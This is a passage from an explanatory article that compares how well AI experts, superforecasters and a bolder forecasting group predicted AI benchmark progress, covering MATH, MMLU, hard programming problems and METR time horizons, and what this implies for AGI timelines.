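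The experts had considered the MATH result 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters had, and the MMLU result 3.5 times as likely. For someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022, these results would favour the experts by about eight to one if they were independent. The odds should be lower, because the same improvements in language models raised both scores. The results are still a good reason to prefer the experts' 2046 to the superforecasters' 2060 for "advanced AI", which consisted of similar tests. They are a much weaker reason to prefer the experts' 25% for AI that can replace all labour, since forecasting the scores didn't require either group to predict anything about robots, prices or employers.

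The experts have since made the same mistake. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five of 15 problems, so luck could have affected the score.

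The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon may also soon prove too low. In the spring of 2026, experts expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. At that success rate, the best model could manage tasks of an hour and a half when the survey opened and just over three hours by the time it closed. If AI took until 2030 to reach eight hours, the time horizon would be doubling about once every three years, far more slowly than before.

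These missed forecasts all concern software, and all were too cautious, so anyone using the panel's dates for AGI without a body should consider somewhat earlier ones. The same correction doesn't automatically apply to robots, where older forecasts tended to be too optimistic, or to economic growth, where no forecasts can be scored yet.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled quickly, so they could see their mistakes and adjust. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether this skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050 and learn from the results. But superforecasters seem to have adjusted to the recent surprises, since their dates for AGI and for eight-hour tasks are now earlier than the experts'.

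A group with much bolder views has a better record on benchmarks. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. They chose to take part, and one good year could be luck, but their accuracy is a reason to take the 2030 date seriously. Although they predicted benchmarks well, they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.
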